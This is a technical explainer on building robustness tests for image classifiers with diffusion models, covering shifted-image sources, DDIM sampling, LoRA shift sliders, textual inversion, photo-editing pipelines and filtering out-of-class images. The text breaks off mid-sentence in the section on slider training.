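# Testing image classifiers with generated distribution shifts: diffusion models, LoRA adapters and the filtering of failed images

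## What a generated robustness test is and what it is built from

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in robustness research use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their developers report accuracy on ImageNet photographs that they kept out of training. Those photographs resemble the training photographs, so accuracy on them doesn't show how well the classifier will do in heavy snow or on a drawing. In a generated robustness test, the tester uses an image generator to make pictures of the same kinds of objects under a chosen change, then counts how many more mistakes the classifier makes.

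The difference can be very large. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested ResNet-50, an older but still standard network, on 200 ImageNet classes. The network mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of renditions such as paintings, toys and embroidery. People, by contrast, recognise scenes in line drawings about as quickly as in photographs.

A nuisance shift alters the picture but should not change the correct label. A single accuracy figure for "snow" is rather crude, because snow ranges from a few flakes to a buried object, and a classifier may cope with the first but not the second. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates 14 shifts (eight styles and six kinds of bad weather) at graded strengths. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car company that would want to know how its system deteriorates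 as conditions get worse.

### Four sources of shifted images

The direct way to get pictures of objects in odd positions is to photograph them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to do this at home. Instructions on the worker's phone specified one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, all drawn at random so that the setting gave little hint of the object. Classifiers did 40–45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet. The photographs are clearly realistic, but collecting them took a lot of labour. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which 50,000 survived manual checking. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen. At about 1.5 minutes per object and $10 an hour, a photograph cost roughly 25 cents in wages and a usable one nearly 50, before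 the cost of checking. The method also limits the subject matter, because Barbu and colleagues had to leave out anything large, fixed, dangerous or alive, and workers cannot produce weather such as a blizzard on demand.

Searching for existing pictures is cheaper, but researchers lose most of their control over what the images show. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the 30,000 images of their test set, ImageNet-R, mainly from the photo site Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowdworkers selected the images that matched, and graduate students checked the selection. The choice of classes depended partly on which objects artists depict, since strawberries appear in art more often than radiators. Dünkel and colleagues point out that shape and perspective also change heavily in ImageNet-R, which makes it hard to attribute an error to style alone.

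Computed corruptions sit at the other end. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran ImageNet's validation photographs through 15 distortion algorithms, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. The result is ImageNet-C. They define corruption robustness as

E over c from C [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

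where x is a photograph with label y, f is the classifier, and c is a corruption drawn from a set C. In words, it is the classifier's average accuracy on corrupted photographs, judged against the original labels. Such images cost almost nothing, and every severity starts from the same photograph, so comparisons are clean. The weakness is realism. The snow is an overlay and never settles on anything. Still, the gap from real conditions can be smaller than it looks: Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that results on computed blur tracked results on the real kind.

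3D rendering lets the tester control the scene itself. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, which uses the graphics program Blender to place a 3D model of an object in a chosen setting and vary its pose, size or surface, alone or in combination. The classifier they tested was generally good at recognising an orange at double zoom but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene, which a test of zoom alone would have missed. To check whether such failures also occurred in photographs, they recreated rendered scenes in a real room, using five scenes per object that the classifier had got right and five that it had got wrong. Its success or failure on the photograph matched that on the rendering 85% of the time, while unrelated results would have matched about half the time.

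That is good evidence, but only for objects that somebody has modelled. Leclerc and colleagues covered 16 ImageNet classes, and the particular model of an object mattered a great deal, because one model can represent its class poorly. In an easy pose on a white background, the classifier recognised the rendered baseball every time and the rendered mug 13.4% of the time. On ImageNet's own photographs, it recognised baseballs 66% of the time and mugs 42% of the time.

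*PUG* (2023), a family of datasets from Meta's research laboratory FAIR and its university partners, widens the range by rendering images with the Unreal video-game engine. It includes 88,328 images of 151 ImageNet classes, made from 724 purchased or downloaded 3D assets at about a second per image. A ResNet-50 with 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet reached at most 38.1% on these images when a single factor of the scene varied, and 13.6% when that factor was lighting. Such a large drop even on the mildest factors suggests that the rendered look may itself lower accuracy. Weather is another difficulty, since convincing snow is very hard to model in a conventional rendering pipeline.

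Text-to-image generation needs neither a photographer nor a 3D model. The tester types a prompt such as "a photo of a dog on a beach", and a model such as Stable Diffusion generates the image. This works for any class and any setting that words can describe. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 images in around 350 hours of GPU time, or about three seconds each, after spending some 2,000 hours preparing the model for their shifts. Unlike a 3D scene, a prompt doesn't guarantee what the image will contain, and *PUG* notes that generative models quite commonly ignore part of the prompt. The tester also can't use the prompt to vary a shift gradually, because it either contains the words "in snow" or does not.

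Dünkel and colleagues rate the sources as follows, with their own method in the last row.

| Source of images | Realistic | Scales to many classes and shifts | Graded strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that people collect | yes | no | no |
| Computed corruptions | no | yes | yes |
| 3D rendering | yes | no | yes |
| Text-to-image prompts | yes | yes | no |
| Text-to-image with LoRA adapters (CNS-Bench) | yes | yes | yes |

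The "realistic" column is the most open to dispute. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) is more critical of rendering, saying that its images often fall short of photographs. For generated images, "realistic" means that they could pass for photographs, which is a weaker property than resembling the photographs in ImageNet.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise. During training, its developers take an image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

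xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where hardly anything of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level t and a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate text encoder computes from a caption. It uses these to predict the noise ε, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. In Stable Diffusion, x₀ is a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the finished result back into pixels.

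To make a new image, the sampler runs the process backwards from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, ε̂, and the sampler uses it to estimate the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

The first such estimates are blurry and unreliable, so the sampler does not stop there. It mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, at the next lower level, and repeats:

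xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

This is the deterministic form of the DDIM sampler. Dünkel and colleagues use DDIM with 100 steps. The only source of randomness is the starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt and network weights give the same image, so a tester can change one of them and attribute any difference in the image to that change.

The text embedding alone often steers too weakly. Samplers therefore make two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between them:

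ε̂ = ε̂(empty) + w · ( ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty) )

When the guidance weight w is 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Dünkel and colleagues set w to 7.5. Higher weights make the images match the prompt more closely but somewhat less varied.

In the early steps of generation, the image is so noisy that the network can set only the broad layout, such as where the animal stands and where the ground ends. Later steps add fur, colour and light to that layout. If a tester includes "in snow" in the prompt from the first step, the layout may change even with the same seed, and the test then compares two different foxes in two different places. Dünkel and colleagues avoid most of this by introducing the shift only after the first quarter of the steps. The fox then stays roughly where it was in the base image (the version with no shift), while its surroundings turn white.

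### Low-rank adapters

What they introduce at that point is a small change to the network's weights. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, W. Retraining every W for every shift would mean storing a full copy of the model each time. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA

Suppose W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 4, B has 1,024 rows and 4 columns and A has 4 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they hold 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. However, BA can change the layer's output only by combinations of B's four columns, whatever the input. That may well be enough for a narrow job such as adding snow. The small size of the adapters makes the design of CNS-Bench practical, because it has a separate adapter for each combination of 14 shifts and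 100 classes, 1,400 in all.

The factor s is the shift scale. At s = 0 the added term is zero, so the model produces the base image. CNS-Bench uses values of s up to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. An adapter that adds one shift in this way is called a slider. It learns the shift from the difference between two text descriptions, one of the class alone and one of the class in the shifted setting. Sliders can be combined by adding their terms, as in W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂. Dünkel and colleagues show grids of images in which snow increases along one axis and cartoon style along the other.

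Doubling s doubles the term added to the weights, but this does not guarantee twice as much snow in the image, or even more snow, because the weights affect the image over dozens of passes through a nonlinear network.

### Images as vectors

Inspecting hundreds of thousands of images by hand is impractical, so testers need an automatic measure of what an image shows, and two existing networks provide one. CLIP, from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors (lists of numbers) and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. DINOv2, from Meta, also turns an image into a vector, but it was trained on images without captions or labels.

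The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1.

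A tester can use CLIP to compare a generated picture with the sentence "A picture of a fox". The tester can also use either network to compare the shifted picture with its base image, which is more informative when the layout hasn't changed. Even a good match between picture and text scores far below 1, so the threshold has to be set from real examples. Dünkel and colleagues estimate that about 90% of ImageNet's validation photographs score above 0.24 for CLIP text alignment.

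The vectors reflect the background as well as the object. *PUG* fed images of rendered animals to nine models that handle both images and text, several of them versions of CLIP, and measured how the image vectors moved when only the background changed. The movements for different animals had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, so a new background shifts the vectors in much the same direction whatever the animal. Changing the animal's texture gave an average of only 0.15. A low similarity score between a snowy picture and its base image may therefore mean that the fox is missing or only that snow was added.

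### The label must still be true

That ambiguity matters because every accuracy figure in these tests compares a classifier's answer with a label, and the label has to be true of the shifted picture. The four sources differ in how far they ensure this. Barbu and colleagues had people check each photograph. In ImageNet-C, the label comes from the original photograph and holds as long as the object remains visible, which is not always the case. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. A renderer's scene file records which object is present. A text-to-image model provides no comparable record. It generates the fox and the snow together, and strengthening the snow effect can make the fox unrecognizable. Dünkel and colleagues call a picture that no longer shows its class an out-of-class image.

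Out-of-class images lower the measured accuracy even when the classifier is robust. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on valid images and q the share of out-of-class images, and assume that all out-of-class images count as errors. The measured accuracy is then (1 − q) · a. A classifier that stays at 90% on valid images however much snow is added will appear to fall to 72% once a fifth of the images no longer show the animal. The generator causes all 18 points of that drop. If q grows with the shift scale, as one would expect when a stronger adapter distorts the image more, the artefact looks like a gradual loss of robustness.

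Discarding every picture that looks doubtful would also remove difficult but valid pictures, which the test is meant to find. Barbu and colleagues therefore told their checkers to reject only clear violations.

A picture can be correctly labelled and still make a questionable test. Many classifiers fail abruptly at one strength of the cartoon shift, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that they may be answering "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. For a comic-strip drawing of a fox, that answer counts as an error, but it doesn't reflect very badly on the classifier. When Vendrow and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate plates with utensils, nearly all the plates were empty, whereas ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. Every label was correct, but a classifier might have failed on those pictures because there was no food. Vendrow and colleagues therefore ask that the object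 also look as it does in the dataset under test.

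## Generating test images from text prompts or edited photographs

The empty plates are a confounding shift, an unintended change that accompanies the intended one and may itself cause the classifier's errors. Stable Diffusion also leaves out the food when the prompt is just "a photo of a plate", so this shift doesn't depend on the utensils. A tester therefore has to bring the base images close to the classifier's dataset before adding any shift. The tester can either teach the generator what the dataset's classes look like and then describe the shift in the prompt, or start from a real photograph and edit it.

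### Matching the base images to the dataset

A class name only loosely describes the photographs ImageNet files under it. When Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with class names, it produced arch bridges whose columns didn't match ImageNet's, among other mismatches. A text encoder may also represent some labels poorly, such as the aircraft type E-170.

Their remedy is textual inversion, a technique for adding a user's own visual concept to a text-to-image model. The text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each word (strictly, each token) in the prompt. Textual inversion adds one new word to that vocabulary and learns its vector v from example pictures. Training uses the diffusion model's own noise-prediction task on the example pictures, with the prompt "a photo of a S", where S is the new word. The optimiser adjusts v to reduce the error:

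v = argmin E[ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, prompt containing v)‖² ]

The average runs over the example pictures, the noise and the noise levels. The diffusion model's weights stay frozen, and only v is trained. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 optimisation steps per class on ImageNet's training photographs and released the 1,000 learned words as ImageNet*. Each word can be used in an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a S on the beach", and the model still generates beaches as well as before. An alternative technique, DreamBooth, retrains the whole diffusion model on the new concept. It can capture more, but it may damage concepts that the model could already generate.

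The word used for "plate" in a prompt can change how much a grass background seems to hurt a classifier. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2% of Stable Diffusion's images of "a plate in the grass". With the learned word for "plate", it was right on 90% of the base images and 75% of the images in grass. Vendrow and colleagues then used the learned word to generate empty plates, and accuracy fell to 6%. Emptiness alone therefore lowered accuracy by 84 points, and grass alone by 15. As a further check, they photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs.

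The 2% reflected a real weakness, but not the one named in the prompt. The example also shows that a learned word can include the things that usually surround an object. Nothing in the training objective separates them from the object, so the word for "plate" produces images with food. This suits a tester who wants to isolate the effect of grass on an ImageNet classifier, but images of empty plates would be more useful for testing a classifier that has to recognise clean plates in a cupboard.

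Dünkel and colleagues used the same technique for their benchmark and measured how much closer it brought the images to ImageNet. They generated pictures of 100 randomly chosen classes with the plain class names and again with learned words, then computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to ImageNet's photographs. FID compares two sets of images through the feature vectors that a pretrained network, Inception, computes for them. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂,

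FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

It is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and it grows as they diverge. The learned words reduced it from 33.8 to 27.1, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on the images rose from 68% to 74%.

That is a real but partial improvement. The ResNet-50 in the study gets about 80% on ImageNet's validation photographs, averaged over all 1,000 classes, so the generated base images still seem somewhat harder than photographs. FID describes whole sets of images, so a tester can't determine from a value of 27.1 whether the remaining difference lies in the objects, the backgrounds or the general look of the pictures. The difference partly cancels out when testers measure an accuracy drop, because they compare generated images with other generated images.

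Newer generators have not obviously closed the gap. *Fast and Useful* (2026) compares ResNet-50 classifiers trained on real and generated images of 100 ImageNet classes. On real validation images, the classifier trained on 500 real photographs per class reached 77.1% accuracy. Classifiers trained only on images from two recent fast generators, FLUX.2-klein and Z-Image-Turbo, reached 17.1% and 14.0%. This test is harsher than the one above because a classifier trained on generated images will also fail if those images lack variety, so the 60-point difference overstates the visual mismatch. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a 2026 generator matches ImageNet when prompted with class names alone.

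### Writing the shift into the prompt

Once the words exist, adding a shift takes only a phrase. Vendrow and colleagues wrote 23 of them:

| Kind of shift | Shifts in ImageNet* |
|---|---|
| Background | grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks |
| Weather | snow, rain, fog |
| Lighting | bright sunlight, dusk, night, studio lighting |
| Colour of the object | blue, green, red, yellow, orange |
| Something else in the picture | a person, a flower |
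| Style | oil painting, pencil sketch, embroidery |

Each of the 23 phrases can be combined with all 1,000 class words, which gives 23,000 combinations, many of them rare in existing pictures. When Vendrow and colleagues searched the web and a large image collection for plates in unusual places, the results often lacked the plate or the place. Some generated images also fail to match their prompts, and the share that passed the team's automatic filter ranged from 29.9% for "a person and a (class)" to 89.9% for bright sunlight.

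The added phrase can also change the layout, even with the same seed. The average accuracy drop is still meaningful, but estimating it takes more images. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 200 base images right and 75% of 200 shifted ones. If the two sets are unrelated, the standard error of the 15-point drop is 3.7 points. If each shifted image keeps the layout of its base image, and every error on a base image recurs on its shifted version, the standard error is 2.5 points.

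Generating more images doesn't help if the prompt shifts the layout in a consistent direction. For example, if "in the snow" tends to produce distant foxes, the measured effect of snow will include the effect of distance. The tester also can't tell whether snow caused the error on a particular picture, because there is no version of that picture without snow.

Grading the strength is harder still. A tester could write "light snow" and "heavy snow", but the adjectives have no fixed spacing and each prompt may bring its own layout. A more systematic idea is to move gradually from one text embedding to another. With e for the embedding of a prompt and s for the strength,

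e(s) = e(fox) + s · ( e(fox in snow) − e(fox) )

Dünkel and colleagues tried this and got reasonable results for some classes, but for others the images stopped looking realistic. The layout sometimes changed even though they introduced the shift only at later steps, and a larger s didn't always produce a stronger shift. They put the strength control into the model's weights instead.

### Editing a real photograph

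A real photograph from the test set already matches ImageNet without a learned word. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic pipeline that edits such photographs one concept at a time. The study started from 750 validation photographs in 15 classes, such as "dog sled" and "hockey puck", that classifiers tend to recognise partly from the object's surroundings.

The pipeline first uses BLIP-2, a captioning model, to describe the photograph, for example as "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table". A language model then rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the domain (from a photo to a painting, say). It might change the wooden table to a marble one, or add a thunderstorm. To train a model to change only one part, Prabhu and colleagues collected about 600 example rewrites from GPT-3.5 and used LoRA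 to fine-tune the smaller LLaMA-7B on them.

The rewrite must not change the correct label, so the pipeline uses a language model to compare the meaning of the edited words with that of the class name, and discards rewrites where the two are too similar. It also discards rewrites that barely differ from the original wording. In a hand check of 500 rewrites, 89% made the requested kind of change, and the automatic check missed 1.6% of those it should have discarded. Most of the missed rewrites affect the label indirectly. For a picture of the class "space bar", the check allowed "typewriter" to become "painting" because neither word is similar to "space bar", but a painting doesn't usually have a space bar.

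Next the pipeline finds the starting noise from which the diffusion model would have generated this photograph by running the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards, adding the predicted noise at each step instead of removing it. The result is approximate, since each prediction comes from a slightly less noisy picture than the step requires. With weak guidance the errors stay small. At the usual guidance weight of 7.5, the sampler amplifies them, and the regenerated picture differs more from the photograph.

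Null-text inversion corrects the drift through the empty prompt that guidance relies on, because the embedding of that prompt is free to change. The method records the path z of the weakly guided inversion. It then generates forwards at full guidance and, at each step, adjusts the empty-prompt embedding ∅ₜ so as to stay on the recorded path:

minimise over ∅ₜ: ‖ zₜ₋₁ − S(ẑₜ, ∅ₜ, c) ‖²

Here ẑₜ is the current picture, c is the caption and S is one sampling step. Neither the caption nor the model's weights have changed so far, so the tester can now edit the caption.

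A new caption alone could rearrange the whole scene. The editing method, prompt-to-prompt, prevents this by using the network's cross-attention maps, which record where in the picture each word has an effect. The pipeline generates from the recovered noise with the new caption but inserts the maps from the original caption for 80% of the steps, so "marble table" affects the same area as "wooden table" did. For a fraction f of the steps, the pipeline also reuses the self-attention maps, which relate parts of the picture to one another. A high f preserves the layout but can block large edits, so a new background or new weather needs a lower f than a new adjective. The pipeline tries six values of f from 0.4 to 0.9.

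To judge the results, it uses CLIP's image encoder E_I and text encoder E_T. With x and c for the original image and caption, and x′ and c′ for the edited ones, the directional similarity is

cos( E_I(x′) − E_I(x), E_T(c′) − E_T(c) )

This cosine is high when the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption. It suits edited images better than a plain comparison of the edited image x′ with the original x, which would favour edits that do nothing. The pipeline keeps an edited image only if its cosine is above 0.2 and it matches the new caption better than the old one. 781 edited images passed. The paper prints the formula as 1 minus this cosine, which is probably a slip, because the rule keeps high values.

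| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Edited after a random word swap | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| Edited after a one-concept rewrite | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The second row is a control. Prabhu and colleagues passed every photograph through the inversion and back without changing the caption, and accuracy hardly changed. Passing a picture through the diffusion model therefore doesn't cause the errors by itself. Images generated from only a prompt can't be checked this way because they have no original.

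The drops of 4 to 8 points in the last row are harder to interpret. Fifteen people judged 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If classifiers get all of the other 5% wrong, a ResNet-50 that is perfectly robust to the edits would still fall from 79.9% to 0.95 × 79.9 = 75.9%, about 4 of its nearly 6 lost points. For ConvNeXt, the same calculation gives 81.1%, which accounts for its entire drop, but for CLIP it explains only about 3 of the 8 points. Fifty images are too few to estimate the 5% precisely, but measuring drops this small requires a cleaner test set than this one has been shown to be.

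The mix of classes also complicates the reported drop, which is the average over all edited images minus the average over all originals. Some classes supplied many more edits than others. Swimming caps were among the most numerous, and their edited images were among the hardest for every classifier, so they may account for part of the drop.

Prabhu and colleagues also measured how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class changed between each photograph and its edited version. This comparison does use matched pairs, although it counts rises and falls alike. Background edits changed confidence the most, but they were also the least reliable. The human judges gave them the lowest marks for carrying out the request (3.3 out of 5), because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

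The pipeline looks more convincing for finding particular weaknesses. Confidence in "dog sled" fell sharply when the editor replaced the dogs with another breed, even one commonly used for sledding. Turning photographs into paintings lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy in all but one of the 15 classes. A tester can check hypotheses like these with real pictures. The hypotheses still need care because the editor may change more than the caption specifies. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the editor also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender.

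### Swapping a single attribute

Image generators fail to draw some combinations of features even when the prompt describes them clearly. FLUX.1-dev, a newer model than Stable Diffusion, tends to draw an ordinary jay with a blue crown when the prompt specifies a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) work around this by generating two images side by side from the same starting noise. One prompt describes the jay with a yellow crown, and the other describes just "a bird" with a yellow crown, which the model draws easily.

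At every step, their method (tied diffusion guidance) compares the two noise predictions element by element. Where they are closest, it replaces both with their average, and everywhere else each picture keeps its own. The share η of averaged elements depends on the time t, which runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image:

η = ( (t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min) )¹⁰

η is 1 above t_max, where the two pictures develop as one, and 0 below t_min, where they develop independently. For colours, Bader and colleagues set t_min to 0.2 and t_max to 0.9. With these values, the method averages about 21% of the elements at t = 0.8 and only about 0.1% at t = 0.55. The jay takes on the yellow crown during the short shared phase and develops its own details afterwards. The method then discards the second bird.

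Even so, most generated images are discarded. For each pairing of a bird and an attribute, Bader and colleagues generated 500 images and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores from a question-answering model for the attribute being present. They dropped pairings that yielded fewer than 50 and ended with 38,400 images of 33 species. People checked a sample and found that 98.9% of the attributes were correct.

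The dataset tests concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes such as "yellow crown" before they name the species, so that people can inspect the reasons for a prediction. On real bird photographs, these models got up to 96.9% of attributes right. On the generated images, the best model detected the new attribute 45.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for people and 50% for guessing. The images are the clearest tenth of the generator's output, so faint or ambiguous crowns are unlikely to explain the low score, and the models seem to infer the crown from the species instead.

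A new crown colour isn't quite a nuisance shift, because it changes the correct answer to the question being asked. Before using such images in an ordinary classifier test, the tester would have to decide whether a jay with a yellow crown is still a Blue Jay. Tied guidance could also be used for attributes that plainly don't affect the label, such as an unusual colour on a bucket.

### Editors that take instructions

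LANCE needs much of its machinery because its diffusion model could only follow captions. An instruction-based editor takes a picture and a sentence such as "make the table marble" and returns the changed picture, so the tester does not have to handle a full caption, an inversion or attention maps. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) presents one such model, evaluates it on 1,026 user-contributed requests for 108 base images, and also demonstrates style transfer and repeated editing.

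*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) is the closest application to classifiers. An AI agent proposes an attribute the classifier may depend on, uses an image editor to change that attribute in selected images, and measures how the classifier's score changes. Most of the other work tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, but its methods also apply to classifiers.

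The most obvious benefit of generating test images is control over the base image. In *SABRE* (2026), a system that builds such tests automatically, the tester writes one prompt for the base image and another that states what to change and what to preserve. The tester can also use a real photograph as the base image. People then verify the samples.

Local edits also become easier to check. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) used FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to alter one object that a model had named in its explanation. A detector and a segmentation model marked the region where the edit belonged, and the edit counted as valid only if enough pixels changed inside the region and few changed outside it. In an earlier version of the work (2025), the choice between two editors made little difference to the results, which suggests that testers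 may not need the best one. The pixel check can't help with snow or a painted style, because those shifts are supposed to change nearly every pixel.

Edit instructions can also produce roughly graded changes. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which compares how models and people name unfamiliar objects, applies an edit repeatedly, each time to the previous output. At each level, an automatic judge checks that the change is clearly visible and that nothing else has changed, for example that a new colour hasn't also altered the shape. If the image fails, the judge rewrites the instruction for that object and the editor tries again, up to 10 times. For scale, part removal and artistic style, the judge also stops the sequence when the edit can go no further, as when the object is too small to shrink. The levels come in a sensible order, but the steps may differ in size, and any unwanted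 change the judge misses carries over into every later level.

Editing images with a generative model can be cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to make training data, at a total cost of about 643 renminbi for 5,079 attempted edits. It counted 4,396 of them as successful, so each successful edit cost roughly 0.15 renminbi, or a couple of US cents.

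How reliably a model produces a usable image depends heavily on the change requested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gives acceptance rates for 936 candidate images that contradict what a model would predict. Researchers accepted 90.2% of the changes of shape and 88.9% of the changes of colour, but only 38.5% of the changed spatial relations and 36.4% of the changed counts, such as an animal with an extra leg. The tasks did not include weather or style. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), researchers edited unsafe photographs just enough to make them safe. Unlike a nuisance shift, this kind of edit has to change the label. They found that it gave more realistic pictures than making safe photographs unsafe. They also found that editing models often depart from their instructions, so they checked every result by asking a vision-language model yes/no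 questions and then having a person review it.

An editor can also change parts of a picture when no change was requested. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers instructed Qwen-Image-Edit to preserve the content of a photograph and then mapped the differences. In their published examples, the differences appear on a curtain, a window and a roadside. A classifier could react to such changes, and the tester would attribute the reaction to the requested edit. To control for this, the researchers who reported the acceptance rates above passed the unedited originals through the same Gemini image model as the edited ones, so both sets carry the generator's marks. The reconstruction row in LANCE's results serves the same purpose, and any test built with an editor should include this control.

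### Choosing between the routes

Prompts with learned words suit a tester who wants average results over many classes and settings. They can generate as many images as the budget allows, whereas ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class to edit. They can also generate combinations that would be hard to produce by editing any photograph in the set, such as an embroidered ambulance. However, the images don't come in matched pairs, which makes it much harder to explain a single error.

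Editing is better when the test is meant to explain why a classifier fails on certain pictures, or when any mismatch between the base images and the dataset would spoil the result. For a new project, an instruction-based editor with an unedited control is probably a better starting point than LANCE's original pipeline, because it has far fewer parts that can fail. Tied generation is worth its heavy losses only when the generator fails to produce a combination that the test requires.

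Prompts offer no dependable scale for measuring how much snow makes a classifier fail, and repeated editing offers only a sequence of steps. To measure this, testers need a generator that lets them increase the shift numerically while keeping the seed and prompt fixed.

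## Training LoRA adapters that set the strength of a shift

A LoRA adapter can set the strength of a shift through a number, the shift scale, which multiplies the change that the adapter makes to the weights. CNS-Bench takes its training method from *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which was designed to give artists finer control than a prompt allows over attributes such as a person's age or the intensity of the weather.

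### The training objective

Their derivation starts from the pictures that the adapted model should produce. Let c be a target prompt such as "fox", c₊ a description of what the slider should strengthen, and c₋ a description of what it should weaken. The adapted model should follow the distribution

P*(X | c) ∝ P(X | c) · ( P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X) )^η

P(X | c) is the original model's probability of generating picture X from the plain prompt, so a picture that the original model was unlikely to generate stays unlikely. The ratio is large when the picture fits c₊ better than c₋, and the exponent η sets how strongly the ratio affects the adapted model's probabilities. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two fox pictures, and that c₊ is four times as probable as c₋ given the first picture and equally probable given the second. The adapted model should then generate the first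 picture 4 times as often as the second when η is 1, and 16 times as often when η is 2.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for an actual picture, but sampling requires only the gradient of their logarithm. By Bayes' rule, P(c₊ | X) = P(X | c₊) P(c₊) / P(X), and likewise for c₋. In the ratio, P(X) cancels. P(c₊) / P(c₋) doesn't depend on the picture, so it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log P*(X | c) = ∇ log P(X | c) + η ( ∇ log P(X | c₊) − ∇ log P(X | c₋) )

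A diffusion model's noise prediction is this gradient in another form. For a noisy picture xₜ, Tweedie's formula gives ∇ log P(xₜ | c) ≈ −ε̂(xₜ, c) / √(1 − aₜ). Every term has the same factor, so the target becomes a sum of noise predictions:

ε*(xₜ, c) = ε̂(xₜ, c) + η ( ε̂(xₜ, c₊) − ε̂(xₜ, c₋) )

This step is an approximation, because multiplying distributions and then adding noise doesn't give quite the same result as adding the noise first.

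The adapter has to make the model predict ε* from the plain prompt alone. *FreeSliders* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs no training, describes the loss in *Concept Sliders* as a mean squared error. In symbols,

L = E ‖ ε̂_adapted(xₜ, c) − ε*(xₜ, c) ‖²

Each training step begins with random noise, which the model partly denoises with the prompt c to produce xₜ. The frozen original model then predicts the noise for each of the three descriptions, and these predictions combine into ε*. The model with the adapter makes one prediction from c, and the optimiser adjusts only the adapter's matrices to bring that prediction closer to ε*. Training requires no photographs of snow, so the slider can learn only what the original model already associates with the words.

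The term ε̂(xₜ, c) keeps a fox in the picture, and ε̂(xₜ, c₊) moves the picture towards snow. Subtracting ε̂(xₜ, c₋) removes what the predictions for c₊ and c₋ have in common, which is most of each prediction, since both estimate the same noise.

One pair of descriptions can also change things that the tester wanted to keep. In *Concept Sliders*, a slider trained on "young" and "old" changed the apparent race or gender in 36% of test images. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeat the pair for each of several attributes p that should stay fixed, and add up the differences:

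ε*(xₜ, c) = ε̂(xₜ, c) + η Σₚ ( ε̂(xₜ, (c₊, p)) − ε̂(xₜ, (c₋, p)) )

When race names are the attributes, each "young" prompt has an "old" prompt with the same race, so the two sets of prompts no longer differ in race. This cut the share of altered images to 10%.

Dünkel and colleagues use a simpler objective without preservation terms. They describe the class alone and the class in the shift, which suggests the target

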